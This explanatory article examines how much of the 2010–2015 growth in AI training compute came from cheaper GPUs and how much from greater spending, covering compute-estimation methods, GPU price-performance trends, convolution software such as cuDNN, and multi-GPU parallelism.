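# Cheaper hardware and greater spending in the growth of AI training compute, 2010–2015

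## What grew, and how the growth can be divided

A machine-learning model acquires its abilities through training, in which a computer runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Researchers can estimate how much arithmetic this took for a given model. Between 2010 and 2015, the amount used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, several times faster than computer chips were improving. On the central estimates, cheaper hardware explains about a fifth of that growth, measured in logarithms, and greater spending explains most of the rest.

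### Terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed. A chip that runs at 10¹² FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10¹⁵ FLOP. *Training compute* means the total FLOP in the final training run, which produced the published model. It excludes trial and failed runs, mostly because papers seldom report them.

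The doubling time of a steadily growing quantity is the time it takes to double. A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a year. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Moore's law is the usual yardstick. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. People often apply the law to computing speed as well, but even then it covers only a single chip, not how many chips a laboratory buys or how long it runs them.

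### How researchers estimate training compute

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 123 "milestone" models from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a paper had to describe a system that learns, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one mark of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important improvement on earlier results, or use in a notable setting. The team then dropped five models with abnormally little compute for their date.

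Where a paper did not state its training compute, the figure had to be reconstructed using two methods from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Both methods can be illustrated with AlexNet, the University of Toronto image classifier that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012.

The first method counts operations. Passing one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as 2 FLOP. Learning from the image also requires working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which triples the total. The Toronto researchers ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times. Multiplying these numbers gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP; Amodei and Hernandez report 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

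The second method, GPU time, doesn't require knowing the network's design. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Each had a theoretical peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Training programs don't keep a chip fully busy, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed the chips ran at a third of their peak. Two chips running at that rate for 5.5 days perform 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is within about 6% of the operation count.

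Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two, but some estimates are further off. For Seq2Seq, a Google translation model from 2014, OpenAI gives 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by one method and 8.1 × 10¹⁸ by the other, whereas the current database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives 5.6 × 10¹⁹, roughly seven times as much. The assumed share of peak is another source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a companion summary of the 2022 paper, says that the team often assumed 10%, and often guessed which GPU a laboratory had used from the year of publication. Using 10% instead of OpenAI's 33% changes an estimate by a factor of about three.

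Errors in the compute estimates bias the growth rate only if they get proportionally larger or smaller over time. If every estimate is three times too high, the growth rate is unchanged. But if engineers kept their chips much busier in 2015 than in 2010, and the estimators assumed the same utilization throughout, the estimates would understate growth.

### How fast training compute grew

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 to 2016 it doubled every 5.3 months.

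The second figure rests on only 20 models. Its 95% interval, 3.9 to 8.5 months, comes from resampling the models a thousand times and multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two. Over five years, that interval corresponds to growth of anywhere from about 130-fold (doubling every 8.5 months) to about 43,000-fold (doubling every 3.9 months). The models also scatter widely around any trend line. Epoch AI's entries for notable models from 2015 span nearly five orders of magnitude, from a Cambridge language model at 5.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to AlphaGo Fan, an early version of DeepMind's Go-playing program, at 3.8 × 10²⁰.

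Another estimate uses only models that set a new record for compute. It gives a doubling time of 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016, but it is based on just seven models, and its interval runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues caution against relying on record-setting models because outliers dominate the fit.

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez had estimated a much faster rate, a doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. They used about 15 models, chosen because they "used a lot of compute for their time", and their window ran well past 2015. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to nearly the same window, from AlexNet in September 2012 to the game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months for all 31 models, and 4.5 months after excluding seven unusually large ones. Twice the data therefore gives a rate close to the 2018 estimate, provided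 the analysis covers those years and includes the unusually large models.

There may have been a single trend that slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues favor a different explanation, that large companies began a separate class of models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo and using 10 to 100 times the usual compute. In that case, a single line fitted to both classes would be too steep. They acknowledge that they first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. The disagreement hardly matters for growth between 2010 and 2015, because the proposed split comes at the very end of that period.

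The estimate for one of the end points has also changed since. The 300,000-fold increase in OpenAI's title runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet, perhaps because the new figure leaves out the computation used to generate practice games. But the same list puts Google's translation system of September 2016 at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which means that compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to that system. Training compute for the largest projects therefore did grow at about the rate Amodei and Hernandez gave, doubling every 3.4 months.

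Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with more than three times as many estimates. It found that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months. For frontier models, those among the ten largest to date when released, the factor was 5.3 a year (4.9 to 5.7), a doubling every 5.0 months.

Those rates draw mostly on models from after 2015. When the data end at June 2020, closer to the period at issue, the gap between the two groups widens, with training compute growing by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the fast early growth at the frontier to a "compute overhang", in which experiments used much less compute than existing hardware could provide. Developers could therefore scale up quickly until runs of around 10²² FLOP began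 to require large dedicated clusters.

Training compute doubled roughly every six months over this period. At that rate, it doubles ten times in five years, growing by a factor of 1,024. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, the growth over five years would be a factor of about 5.7. Something other than denser chips must account for the remaining factor of about 180.

### Two ways to divide the growth

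The GPU-time method already contains one way of splitting training compute into parts:

compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the run achieves. The physical ways for a laboratory to get more compute are to add chips, buy faster ones, raise utilisation or train for longer.

To bring in money, one needs a definition of what a run costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) adopts a narrow one: the part of the hardware's purchase price that the final run uses up. If a chip lasts two years and a run occupies it for one month, the run uses up a twenty-fourth of its price. In general,

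training cost = chips × price per chip × time ÷ hardware lifetime

Rearranging, chips × time equals training cost × lifetime ÷ price per chip. Put that into the first identity and a second one follows:

compute = training cost × price-performance × utilisation × hardware lifetime

Price-performance is a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its price. As a check, suppose AlexNet's two GPUs cost $500 each and would have lasted two years in constant use. The 5.5 days of training then used up about $7.50 of the $1,000 purchase price. Each dollar bought 3.16 × 10⁹ FLOP/s of peak speed, the chips achieved a third of that, and two years is 63 million seconds. Multiplying $7.50 by these three figures gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the same total as before.

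Both identities hold exactly, but they divide the same growth differently. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one and costs twice as much, a laboratory that replaces its chips one for one doubles its compute. That doubling counts as faster chips in the first identity and as higher training cost in the second, because price-performance has not changed. If instead the old chip falls to half its price and the laboratory buys twice as many for the same money, the doubling counts as more chips in the first identity and as better price-performance in the second. Evidence that chips became faster is therefore not evidence that computation became cheaper, or vice versa.

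Parallelism, the use of many chips at once, is already counted in spending, because training cost depends on chips multiplied by time. Ten chips for one day cost the same as one chip for ten days and, at equal utilisation, perform the same number of operations. Listing "more chips" and "bigger budgets" as separate causes in the second identity would therefore count the same thing twice. OpenAI names two main drivers of the growth: researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel, and they were willing to pay for them. These are consistent if the first made the second practical, since few people would wait three years for one chip to finish what a hundred could do in eleven days. Parallelism does affect utilisation, which falls when chips wait for one another. Large clusters also need switches and cables, which Epoch AI's simple cost formula omits.

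### Why the shares are in logarithms

Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years, which is a factor of 4 over five years. If total compute grew by a factor of 1,024, and utilisation and hardware lifetime did not change, spending must have grown by a factor of 256.

Counting added FLOP can't show how much of the growth came from cheaper hardware, because the result depends on whether hardware or spending is counted first. If compute starts at 1 unit and hardware is counted first, hardware raises compute from 1 to 4 and spending then raises it to 1,024. Hardware accounts for 3 of the 1,023 added units, or 0.3%. If spending is counted first, it raises compute from 1 to 256 and hardware then raises it to 1,024, so hardware accounts for 75% of the added units.

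Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 1,024 is ten doublings, of which two came from cheaper hardware and eight from spending, so hardware's share is 20% whichever is counted first. Epoch AI applies the same method to the first identity for frontier models after 2018, and finds that about two-fifths of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and a quarter from faster chips. It left out utilisation because only 22 of the models had usable figures.

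When compute and price-performance grow at steady rates, hardware's share of the growth equals the doubling time of compute divided by the doubling time of price-performance, which is 30 months here. This makes it easy to see how much the share depends on which estimate of compute growth is used.

| Growth estimate | Models | Doubling time of compute | Share from cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
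| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable, 2010–2016 | 5.3 months | 18% |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Record-setting, 2009–2016 | 7.2 months | 24% |
| OpenAI | High-compute, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11% |
| Epoch AI | Notable, 2010 to June 2020 | 7.2 months | 24% |
| Epoch AI | Frontier, 2010 to June 2020 | 4.3 months | 14% |
| Epoch AI | Notable, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months | 20% |

The interval around the first row, 3.9 to 8.5 months, corresponds to a hardware share of 13% to 28%. An early calculation gives a similar range. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) took OpenAI's growth rate, assumed that the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware then accounts for 8% to 24% of the growth. All of these estimates put hardware's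 share well below half.

The spending share is less certain than the hardware share because it is what remains after the hardware share is subtracted. Epoch AI assumes 35% utilisation and a two-year hardware lifetime for every model, and on that basis estimates that training cost grew by about 0.5 OOMs a year. If laboratories learned to use their chips better, some of the growth attributed to spending came from higher utilisation. The shares also do not show what would have happened if prices had stayed constant. With the same budgets, compute in 2015 would have been a quarter of what it was, but falling prices may have been one reason laboratories thought larger experiments were worth paying for, an effect that this kind of division cannot detect.

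## How fast computation became cheaper

The 30-month doubling time used above comes from *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), in which Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI compared the speed and price of 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021. They merged a list of 223 Nvidia and AMD cards compiled by the Median Group, a research organization, with a list of 413 Nvidia, AMD and Intel cards published by Sun and colleagues in 2019. They then removed duplicates and near-identical versions of the same card. They also excluded cards from before 2006, because those cards predate general-purpose computing on GPUs and most of their data sheets don't list a peak speed.

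For each remaining card, they divided peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training at the time, by the inflation-adjusted price. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this ratio against release date. The line rises by 0.122 orders of magnitude a year, which means the ratio doubles every 2.46 years. They repeated the fit for two smaller groups of cards. The last column below shows hardware's implied share of the growth in training compute for each fit, assuming training compute doubled every six months.

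| Cards | Number | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth over five years | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) | 4.1-fold | 20% |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) | 5.3-fold | 24% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) | 3.2-fold | 17% |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu prefer 2.5 years to the figure in the second row, even though the second row covers the cards that researchers actually trained on. The older machine-learning cards offered middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. If laboratories choose better-value cards over time, the trend for those cards will be steeper even if hardware improves no faster than before. Over five years, the first two rows differ by a factor of 1.3, so a move to cards offering 30% better value relative to the rest of the market would explain the gap.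 The sample of 26 is also too small to tell the two rates apart statistically. Epoch AI considers anything below two years or above three implausible, which puts hardware's share between 17% and 25%.

Speed per dollar rose mostly because cards got faster. Peak speed doubled every 2.31 years, only slightly faster than speed per dollar did, so inflation-adjusted prices rose by about 2% a year. A laboratory that replaced its cards one for one would have doubled its computing power every two or three years at nearly constant cost.

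Earlier estimates had disagreed much more. The Median Group's 2018 estimate was a doubling every 1.5 years, or tenfold in five years. Bergal's 2019 estimate for 32-bit arithmetic was a doubling every 4.4 years, or 2.2-fold in five years. Epoch AI found errors in the Median Group's estimate, which the group has since corrected, and objected that Bergal's method, which follows only the best cards to date, can leave as few as nine data points. Older studies, mostly of ordinary processors, gave doubling times of 1.6 to 2.3 years. Hardware's share of the growth is 11% under the slowest of these estimates and 33% under the fastest, so spending contributed more in either case.

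The only figure that would change this conclusion is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or double every 1.1 years. The law covers speed but not price, and Epoch AI found that it greatly overstates the trend even in speed. A later version puts the gain at a thousandfold from 2016 to 2024. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version uses only five chips and compares 16-bit arithmetic on the first with 4-bit arithmetic on the last.

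### The cards of 2010–2015

A trend line fitted to fifteen years of data could obscure slower or faster progress between 2010 and 2015. Three generations of Nvidia chips came out in that period: Fermi, Kepler and Maxwell. Most of the prices below come from launch reviews by Ryan Smith of the hardware site AnandTech: *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580* (2010), *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 680 Review* (2012) and *The NVIDIA GeForce GTX 780 Ti Review* (2013). The price of the GTX 980 comes from TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 980*. Each core in these chips can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so peak FLOP/s is the number of cores times the clock speed times two. For the GTX 680 and GTX 980, this calculation matches Nvidia's own figures.

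| Card | Design | Release | Launch price | Peak FLOP/s | Memory | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | Fermi | November 2010 | $499 | 1.58 × 10¹² | 1.5 GB | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| GTX 680 | Kepler | March 2012 | $499 | 3.09 × 10¹² | 2 GB | 6.2 × 10⁹ |
| GTX Titan | Kepler | February 2013 | $999 | 4.50 × 10¹² | 6 GB | 4.5 × 10⁹ |
| GTX 780 Ti | Kepler | November 2013 | $699 | 5.04 × 10¹² | 3 GB | 7.2 × 10⁹ |
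| GTX 980 | Maxwell | September 2014 | $549 | 4.61 × 10¹² | 4 GB | 8.4 × 10⁹ |

Fermi ran its cores at twice the speed of the rest of the chip. Kepler dropped the fast clock and used many more cores, so the GTX 680 has three times as many cores as the GTX 580 but slightly less than twice the peak speed. A new manufacturing process made room for the extra cores. The GTX 680 has 3.5 billion transistors in 294 square millimeters, against 3 billion in about 520 for the GTX 580, so density doubled in 16 months. Density then stalled because Nvidia made the later Kepler cards and all the Maxwell cards covered here on the same process, and it got more speed mainly by making chips bigger. The Titan X, the largest Maxwell card in Guru3D's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 980 Ti Review*, has 8 billion transistors. Its core count and clock speed give a peak of about 6.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

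FLOP/s per dollar followed the same pattern. It nearly doubled between the GTX 580 and the GTX 680, then rose by only 36% over the next two and a half years, a pace at which doubling would take 5.7 years.

From the GTX 580 to the GTX 980, performance per dollar rose 2.65-fold in a little under four years, doubling every 2.7 years. A line fitted through all five cards gives a doubling time of 3.0 years. Both are slower than Epoch AI's 2.46-year trend, partly because Epoch AI adjusted for inflation and the table does not. Assuming inflation of 2% a year, the same adjustment would shorten the doubling times to 2.5 and 2.8 years.

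Other small choices matter about as much. Nvidia told reviewers that the GTX 580 would cost $499, but Legit Reviews' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 GF110 Fermi Video Card Review* reported launch-day prices of $559.99 or more, before a temporary 10% discount. Kepler and Maxwell cards can also run above their base speed for a time, and some databases use this "boost" clock, including TechPowerUp, which lists the GTX 780 Ti at 5.35 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Using either the shop price for the GTX 580 or the boost clock for the GTX 980 also shortens the estimated doubling time from 2.7 years to about 2.5. Making both changes and adjusting for inflation shortens it to a little over two years. A handful of cards is enough to confirm that the doubling time was between two and three years, but not to show whether this period was slower than the long-run trend.

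Competition also affected prices. Smith called the GTX 680's price conservative for such a small chip, and judged that neither Nvidia nor AMD was in a hurry to start a price war. A price war began in late 2013, when AMD released a card that rivalled Nvidia's best for hundreds of dollars less. Nvidia cut the price of the GTX 780 from $649 to $499 within six months of its launch. The GTX 770, which has as many cores as the GTX 680, fell to $330. At that price it offered a peak of 9.7 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, more than the GTX 980 did at its launch ten months later.

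### What else buyers paid for

Few buyers choose a graphics card for peak arithmetic speed alone, as the GTX Titan shows. It delivered 27% fewer FLOP/s per dollar than the GTX 680, which was already a year old. When Nvidia released the faster GTX 780 Ti for $300 less, the Titan stayed on sale at $999. It had twice the memory of the 780 Ti and much faster 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing often needs for its high precision. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 780 Ti Review* recommended the Titan to programmers who wanted that precision without paying for a workstation card. Training a neural network seldom requires 64-bit arithmetic, but it does require memory, since a network too large for one card has to be divided among several.

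Memory also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that across 47 chips used in machine learning, memory capacity doubled every four years and the speed of reading and writing it every 4.1 years, while peak arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Because a core does no arithmetic while it waits for data, peak FLOP/s per dollar increasingly overstates what a buyer gets as this gap widens.

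Peak performance can also understate improvement, as it does for Maxwell. The GTX 980 has a lower peak than the GTX 780 Ti but generally outperformed it. Nvidia had reorganized the cores into smaller blocks and said, according to AnandTech's *Short Bytes*, that each core did about 40% more work than a Kepler core. That figure is for graphics, and the gain in training may have been larger or smaller. Any gain in training counts as higher utilization, so it is not included in price-performance.

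The common complaint that 32-bit figures ignore 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic matters little for 2010–2015. Much of the training in later years relies on these formats, but Nvidia's data-center chips had no dedicated hardware for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016.

The larger problem for this period is that many laboratories trained on data-center cards, which Nvidia builds for servers and sells to companies and universities, rather than on the gaming cards it sells to consumers. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI matched notable models to the hardware that trained them and found that the gaming cards followed the general trend, but the data-center cards offered about 2.5 times fewer FLOP/s per dollar, a gap equal to 3.3 years of improvement at the trend's rate. Part of the premium pays for faster communication between chips, which FLOP/s does not measure. Nvidia publishes no suggested price for these cards,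 and Cottier suspects that another part of the premium is one that large customers negotiate away. If the largest customers pay half the reported price, as Cottier guesses, the gap shrinks to a factor of 1.25.

A constant price premium for data-center cards makes training more expensive but doesn't change how fast FLOP/s per dollar improves. Switching from gaming cards to data-center cards slows that improvement. A laboratory that used gaming cards in 2010 and data-center cards in 2015, and paid the reported prices, would have increased its FLOP/s per dollar by a factor of about 1.6 over the five years, instead of 4.1. Spending would then account for more than 90% of any thousandfold growth in its training compute.

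Buyers would have saved little by waiting for a data-center card's price to fall. Cottier found that three Kepler cards, the K20, K40 and K80, lost only 10% to 20% of their price in the two years after release. They would have lost 43% if old cards had become cheaper as fast as new ones improved.

### Later estimates

Later studies give doubling times from 1.7 years to about 2.5, mostly because they measure different things. Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group at MIT, studied only Nvidia's data-center cards. They covered 102 cards released from 2007 to 2025 and found launch prices for 68. Peak 32-bit speed grew by 51% a year, compared with the 28% that Epoch AI had found for a more varied set of chips, but launch prices rose by 15% a year. Speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years, which is almost exactly the rate in the 2022 study. Del Sozzo and colleagues also report an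 estimate by Baily and colleagues, from a database of gaming, workstation and data-center cards, that the price of a given 32-bit speed fell by 24% a year, which also means that speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years.

This agreement is reassuring, but the studies are not fully independent because they use overlapping lists of cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues also did not adjust for inflation.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find a faster rate for 16-bit arithmetic, 41% a year, or a doubling every two years. None of the extra growth comes from 2010–2015, because they used the 32-bit figure in both series for chips that lacked 16-bit hardware, which includes every chip before 2016. The two series differ only because of Nvidia's later hardware, above all the tensor cores it introduced in 2017, which are circuits specialized for the matrix multiplications that dominate neural-network training.

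The fastest recent estimate is from Epoch AI, which finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). This estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, whereas the 2022 study weighted all cards equally. It also multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not count as an improvement. Growth was very uneven over the three years covered. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The GTX 580 and its successors also improved unevenly, with one big jump followed by slow progress. The rate measured over a few years therefore depends heavily on whether a new generation arrived near the beginning or the end.

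The best estimate for 2010–2015 remains that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. The faster rates mostly reflect chips and number formats introduced after 2015.

### The move from CPUs to GPUs

All of the GPU estimates compare GPUs only with other GPUs, so they leave out the one-time gain from switching from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs. A laboratory that trained on CPUs in 2010 and on GPUs in 2015 benefited from both that switch and the steady improvement of GPUs.

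Researchers disagreed at the time about how much switching to GPUs helped. Raina and colleagues had already moved deep networks onto GPUs in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), the earliest work in Epoch AI's cost data. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee and colleagues, 2010) disputed the more enthusiastic claims for GPUs.

Compute grew by about ten doublings in five years, and improvements in GPUs account for two of them. How much of the rest came from cheaper hardware depends on how much more computation per dollar a laboratory got by switching to GPUs. A hundredfold gain would add 6.6 doublings, and cheaper hardware would then account for most of the laboratory's growth in compute. A threefold gain would add 1.6 doublings, and most of the growth would still come from greater spending.

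A reported GPU speed-up alone doesn't show how much cheaper computation became. It compares two programs as well as two chips, so it will be exaggerated if the GPU program is carefully tuned and the CPU program is not. It also leaves out the price of the hardware, which for a GPU includes the computer with a CPU that it needs to run. Only the difference in peak FLOP/s per dollar belongs under price-performance. If the GPU program also came closer to its chip's peak than the CPU program did, that part of the gain belongs under utilisation.

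The omission can lead to overestimates of how fast spending grew. Epoch AI's main method prices every model as if it had been trained on a GPU of typical value for its date. If GPUs were better value than CPUs, a model trained on CPUs in 2010 cost more than this method estimates, so spending grew less from then on than estimated. This correction applies only to groups that switched to GPUs during the period, because those already using GPUs in 2010 had gained the better value before it began.

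## Using more of each chip, and more chips at once

Better software can get more computation from the same hardware by keeping its cores busier. OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation for GPUs, based on its own experience, and 17% for CPUs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* found utilisation between 30% and 75% in single-GPU experiments with convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the period.

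### Faster convolutions

A convolutional layer slides small filters, each a grid of weights, across an image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products.

GPUs are most efficient when multiplying large matrices, because each number they fetch from memory is used in many calculations. Programmers therefore turned convolutions into matrix multiplications. They wrote the weights of each filter as one row of a matrix, copied each patch of the image that a filter would cover into one column of a second matrix, and multiplied the two.

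But neighboring patches overlap, so the second matrix repeats values many times, up to 81 for a 9 × 9 filter. One common benchmark layer takes in 128 images at a time, with 96 values at each of 64 × 64 positions, or 0.2 GB of data. Written out as patches, the same data fill 12.5 GB, three times the memory of a GTX 980. The program also has to write all of this to the card's main memory and read it back. Some programs saved memory by expanding one image at a time, but the resulting matrices could be too small to keep the GPU busy.

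Nvidia's matrix routine loads small tiles of a matrix into fast on-chip memory and fetches the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones, so it doesn't need the whole matrix at once. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *cuDNN*, used this to avoid storing the full expanded matrix. Their library works out which image values belong in each tile and copies them straight into on-chip memory. This requires some extra integer arithmetic to find the right addresses, but no extra main memory.

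Building cuDNN into Caffe, a popular program for training convolutional networks, made a standard model train 1.36 times as fast on a Tesla K40, one of Nvidia's Kepler data-center cards. cuDNN ran between 0.8 and 2.25 times as fast as cuda-convnet2, a specialized rival that did best with large batches of images. cuDNN also saved memory, which let researchers at the Chinese company Baidu use larger models and batches.

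cuDNN still reached only 23% to 35% of peak speed on the K40, but the same code reached 30% to 51% on the GTX 980, a Maxwell card. The GTX 980's peak speed was 15% higher, yet it ran the five benchmark layers 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. It therefore did 28% to 60% more work per unit of peak speed. Nvidia's claim that a Maxwell core did about 40% more work than a Kepler core seems to hold for neural networks as well as for graphics.

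Lavin (2015), in *maxDNN*, showed that convolution code could still use much more of a chip. The code was written for the GTX 980 in assembly language, which gives the programmer control over individual instructions. On the convolutional layers of a version of AlexNet, it reached 93% to 96% of peak, compared with 33% to 58% for an early release of cuDNN's second version. It reached only 70% on one layer of another classifier, Overfeat. That layer has 96 filters, which the code handles in two blocks of 64, so a quarter of the work is wasted. The code covers only the forward pass, about a third of the arithmetic in training, so these figures don't measure how much of the chip full training runs used.

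### Faster operations and fewer operations

As Lavin points out, a program's running time depends on how many operations its algorithm needs, how efficiently the program performs them and how fast the chip is. cuDNN and maxDNN perform the same operations more efficiently, which raises utilisation. Other methods reduce the number of operations.

One method uses the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which turns a convolution into element-by-element multiplication and can save a lot of arithmetic. Chetlur and colleagues rejected it because it requires padding every filter to the size of the image, which takes up memory. The FFT method also works poorly when the filter moves several pixels at a time, as it does in the early layers of many networks. Winograd's method, which suits small filters, computes four neighboring outputs of a 3 × 3 filter with 16 multiplications instead of 36, but requires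 some extra additions.

The distinction matters for compute estimates. Suppose a run takes ten days and performs 100 units of computation, and new software then halves the time. The table shows how much compute someone would estimate for the run if they didn't know about the new software.

| Software | Training time | Operations performed | Estimate from counting operations | Estimate from GPU time |
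|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 days | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same operations, twice the utilisation | 5 days | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Half the operations, same utilisation | 5 days | 50 | 100 | 50 |

When software performs the same arithmetic faster, counting operations still gives the right answer, but an estimate from GPU time is too low. When software does less arithmetic, the operation count is too high and the estimate from GPU time is right. Operation counts normally assume direct convolution, so if researchers use them to calculate utilisation, savings from FFT or Winograd methods look like higher utilisation, and the apparent figure can even exceed 100%.

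### Dividing a run among several chips

Training programs usually process examples in batches. For each batch, the program works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change, and then adjusts the parameters once.

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model. Each computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, then the GPUs average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. The GPUs have to exchange one number per parameter for each batch, however many examples the batch contains.

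In model parallelism, each GPU holds part of the model, and all of them work on the same examples. When one part needs another's output, the GPUs have to send it between them. This traffic grows with the number of examples and interrupts every forward and backward pass. But model parallelism lets a laboratory train a model too large for one GPU.

Slow connections could cancel out the benefit of more chips. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) considers a model with 250 million parameters and a 1 GB gradient. One GPU could compute that gradient in milliseconds per image, but sending it to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. PCI Express (PCIe), which links the cards inside a computer, carried about 6 GB a second at the time, so sending the gradient over it would take about a sixth of a second.

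In data parallelism, larger batches reduce the traffic per example because the GPUs exchange gradients less often. But the network then learns less from the same number of examples and can end up less accurate. In *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, Krizhevsky (2014) therefore aimed for batches of hundreds or perhaps thousands of examples.

Krizhevsky used a different kind of parallelism for each part of the network. The convolutional layers do 90% to 95% of the computation but hold only about 5% of the parameters, so they suit data parallelism because little gradient data has to be exchanged. Model parallelism works better for the fully connected layers at the end, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before, since these layers hold the other 95% of the parameters but have small outputs.

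When the method uses eight GPUs, each runs its own 128 images through its own copy of the convolutional layers. The first GPU then sends its results to the other seven, and every GPU computes its eighth of the fully connected neurons for those images. The GPUs then work backwards through these layers and return the gradients to the first GPU. Meanwhile, the second GPU sends its results, so most of the communication happens during computation. After each GPU has had its turn, they all work backwards through the convolutional layers and average the gradients for those layers.

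Krizhevsky tested this on a machine with eight K20 cards, training a variant of AlexNet for 90 passes through the ImageNet data. The error rate is the share of test images for which the network's first guess was wrong.

| GPUs | Training time | Speed-up | Total GPU-hours | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 hours | 1 | 98 | 42.3% |
| 2 | 50.2 hours | 1.95 | 100 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 26.2 hours | 3.74 | 105 | 42.6% |
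| 8 | 15.7 hours | 6.25 | 125 | 43.3% |

Part of the lost speed at eight GPUs came from the wiring. The cards sat in two groups of four, and data moving between the groups had to pass through the computer's main memory. The fully connected layers were also too small to divide efficiently. For each image, a GPU needed 2.1 microseconds to compute its share of one layer and 2.7 microseconds to receive the inputs. The error rate rose because the batch grew from 128 images to 1,024. Updating the fully connected layers after every 128 images brought the error down to 42.9% and added only 14 minutes to the training time.

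These were good results for the time. Krizhevsky reported that one earlier group had achieved a 2.2-fold speed-up on four GPUs, and that another had achieved a 3.2-fold speed-up on eight, with an error rate of 45%.

### Google's thousand machines and Stanford's three

The best-known large training run of the period used CPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The images were unlabelled, yet one neuron learned to respond to faces and another to cats. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

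The Google team used both kinds of parallelism. They spread each copy of the model over 169 machines and ran five copies at once, each on a different fifth of the data. Each copy fetched the latest parameters from central servers, computed a gradient and sent it back without waiting for the others. A slow machine held up only one copy, but copies sometimes computed gradients from parameters that others had since changed.

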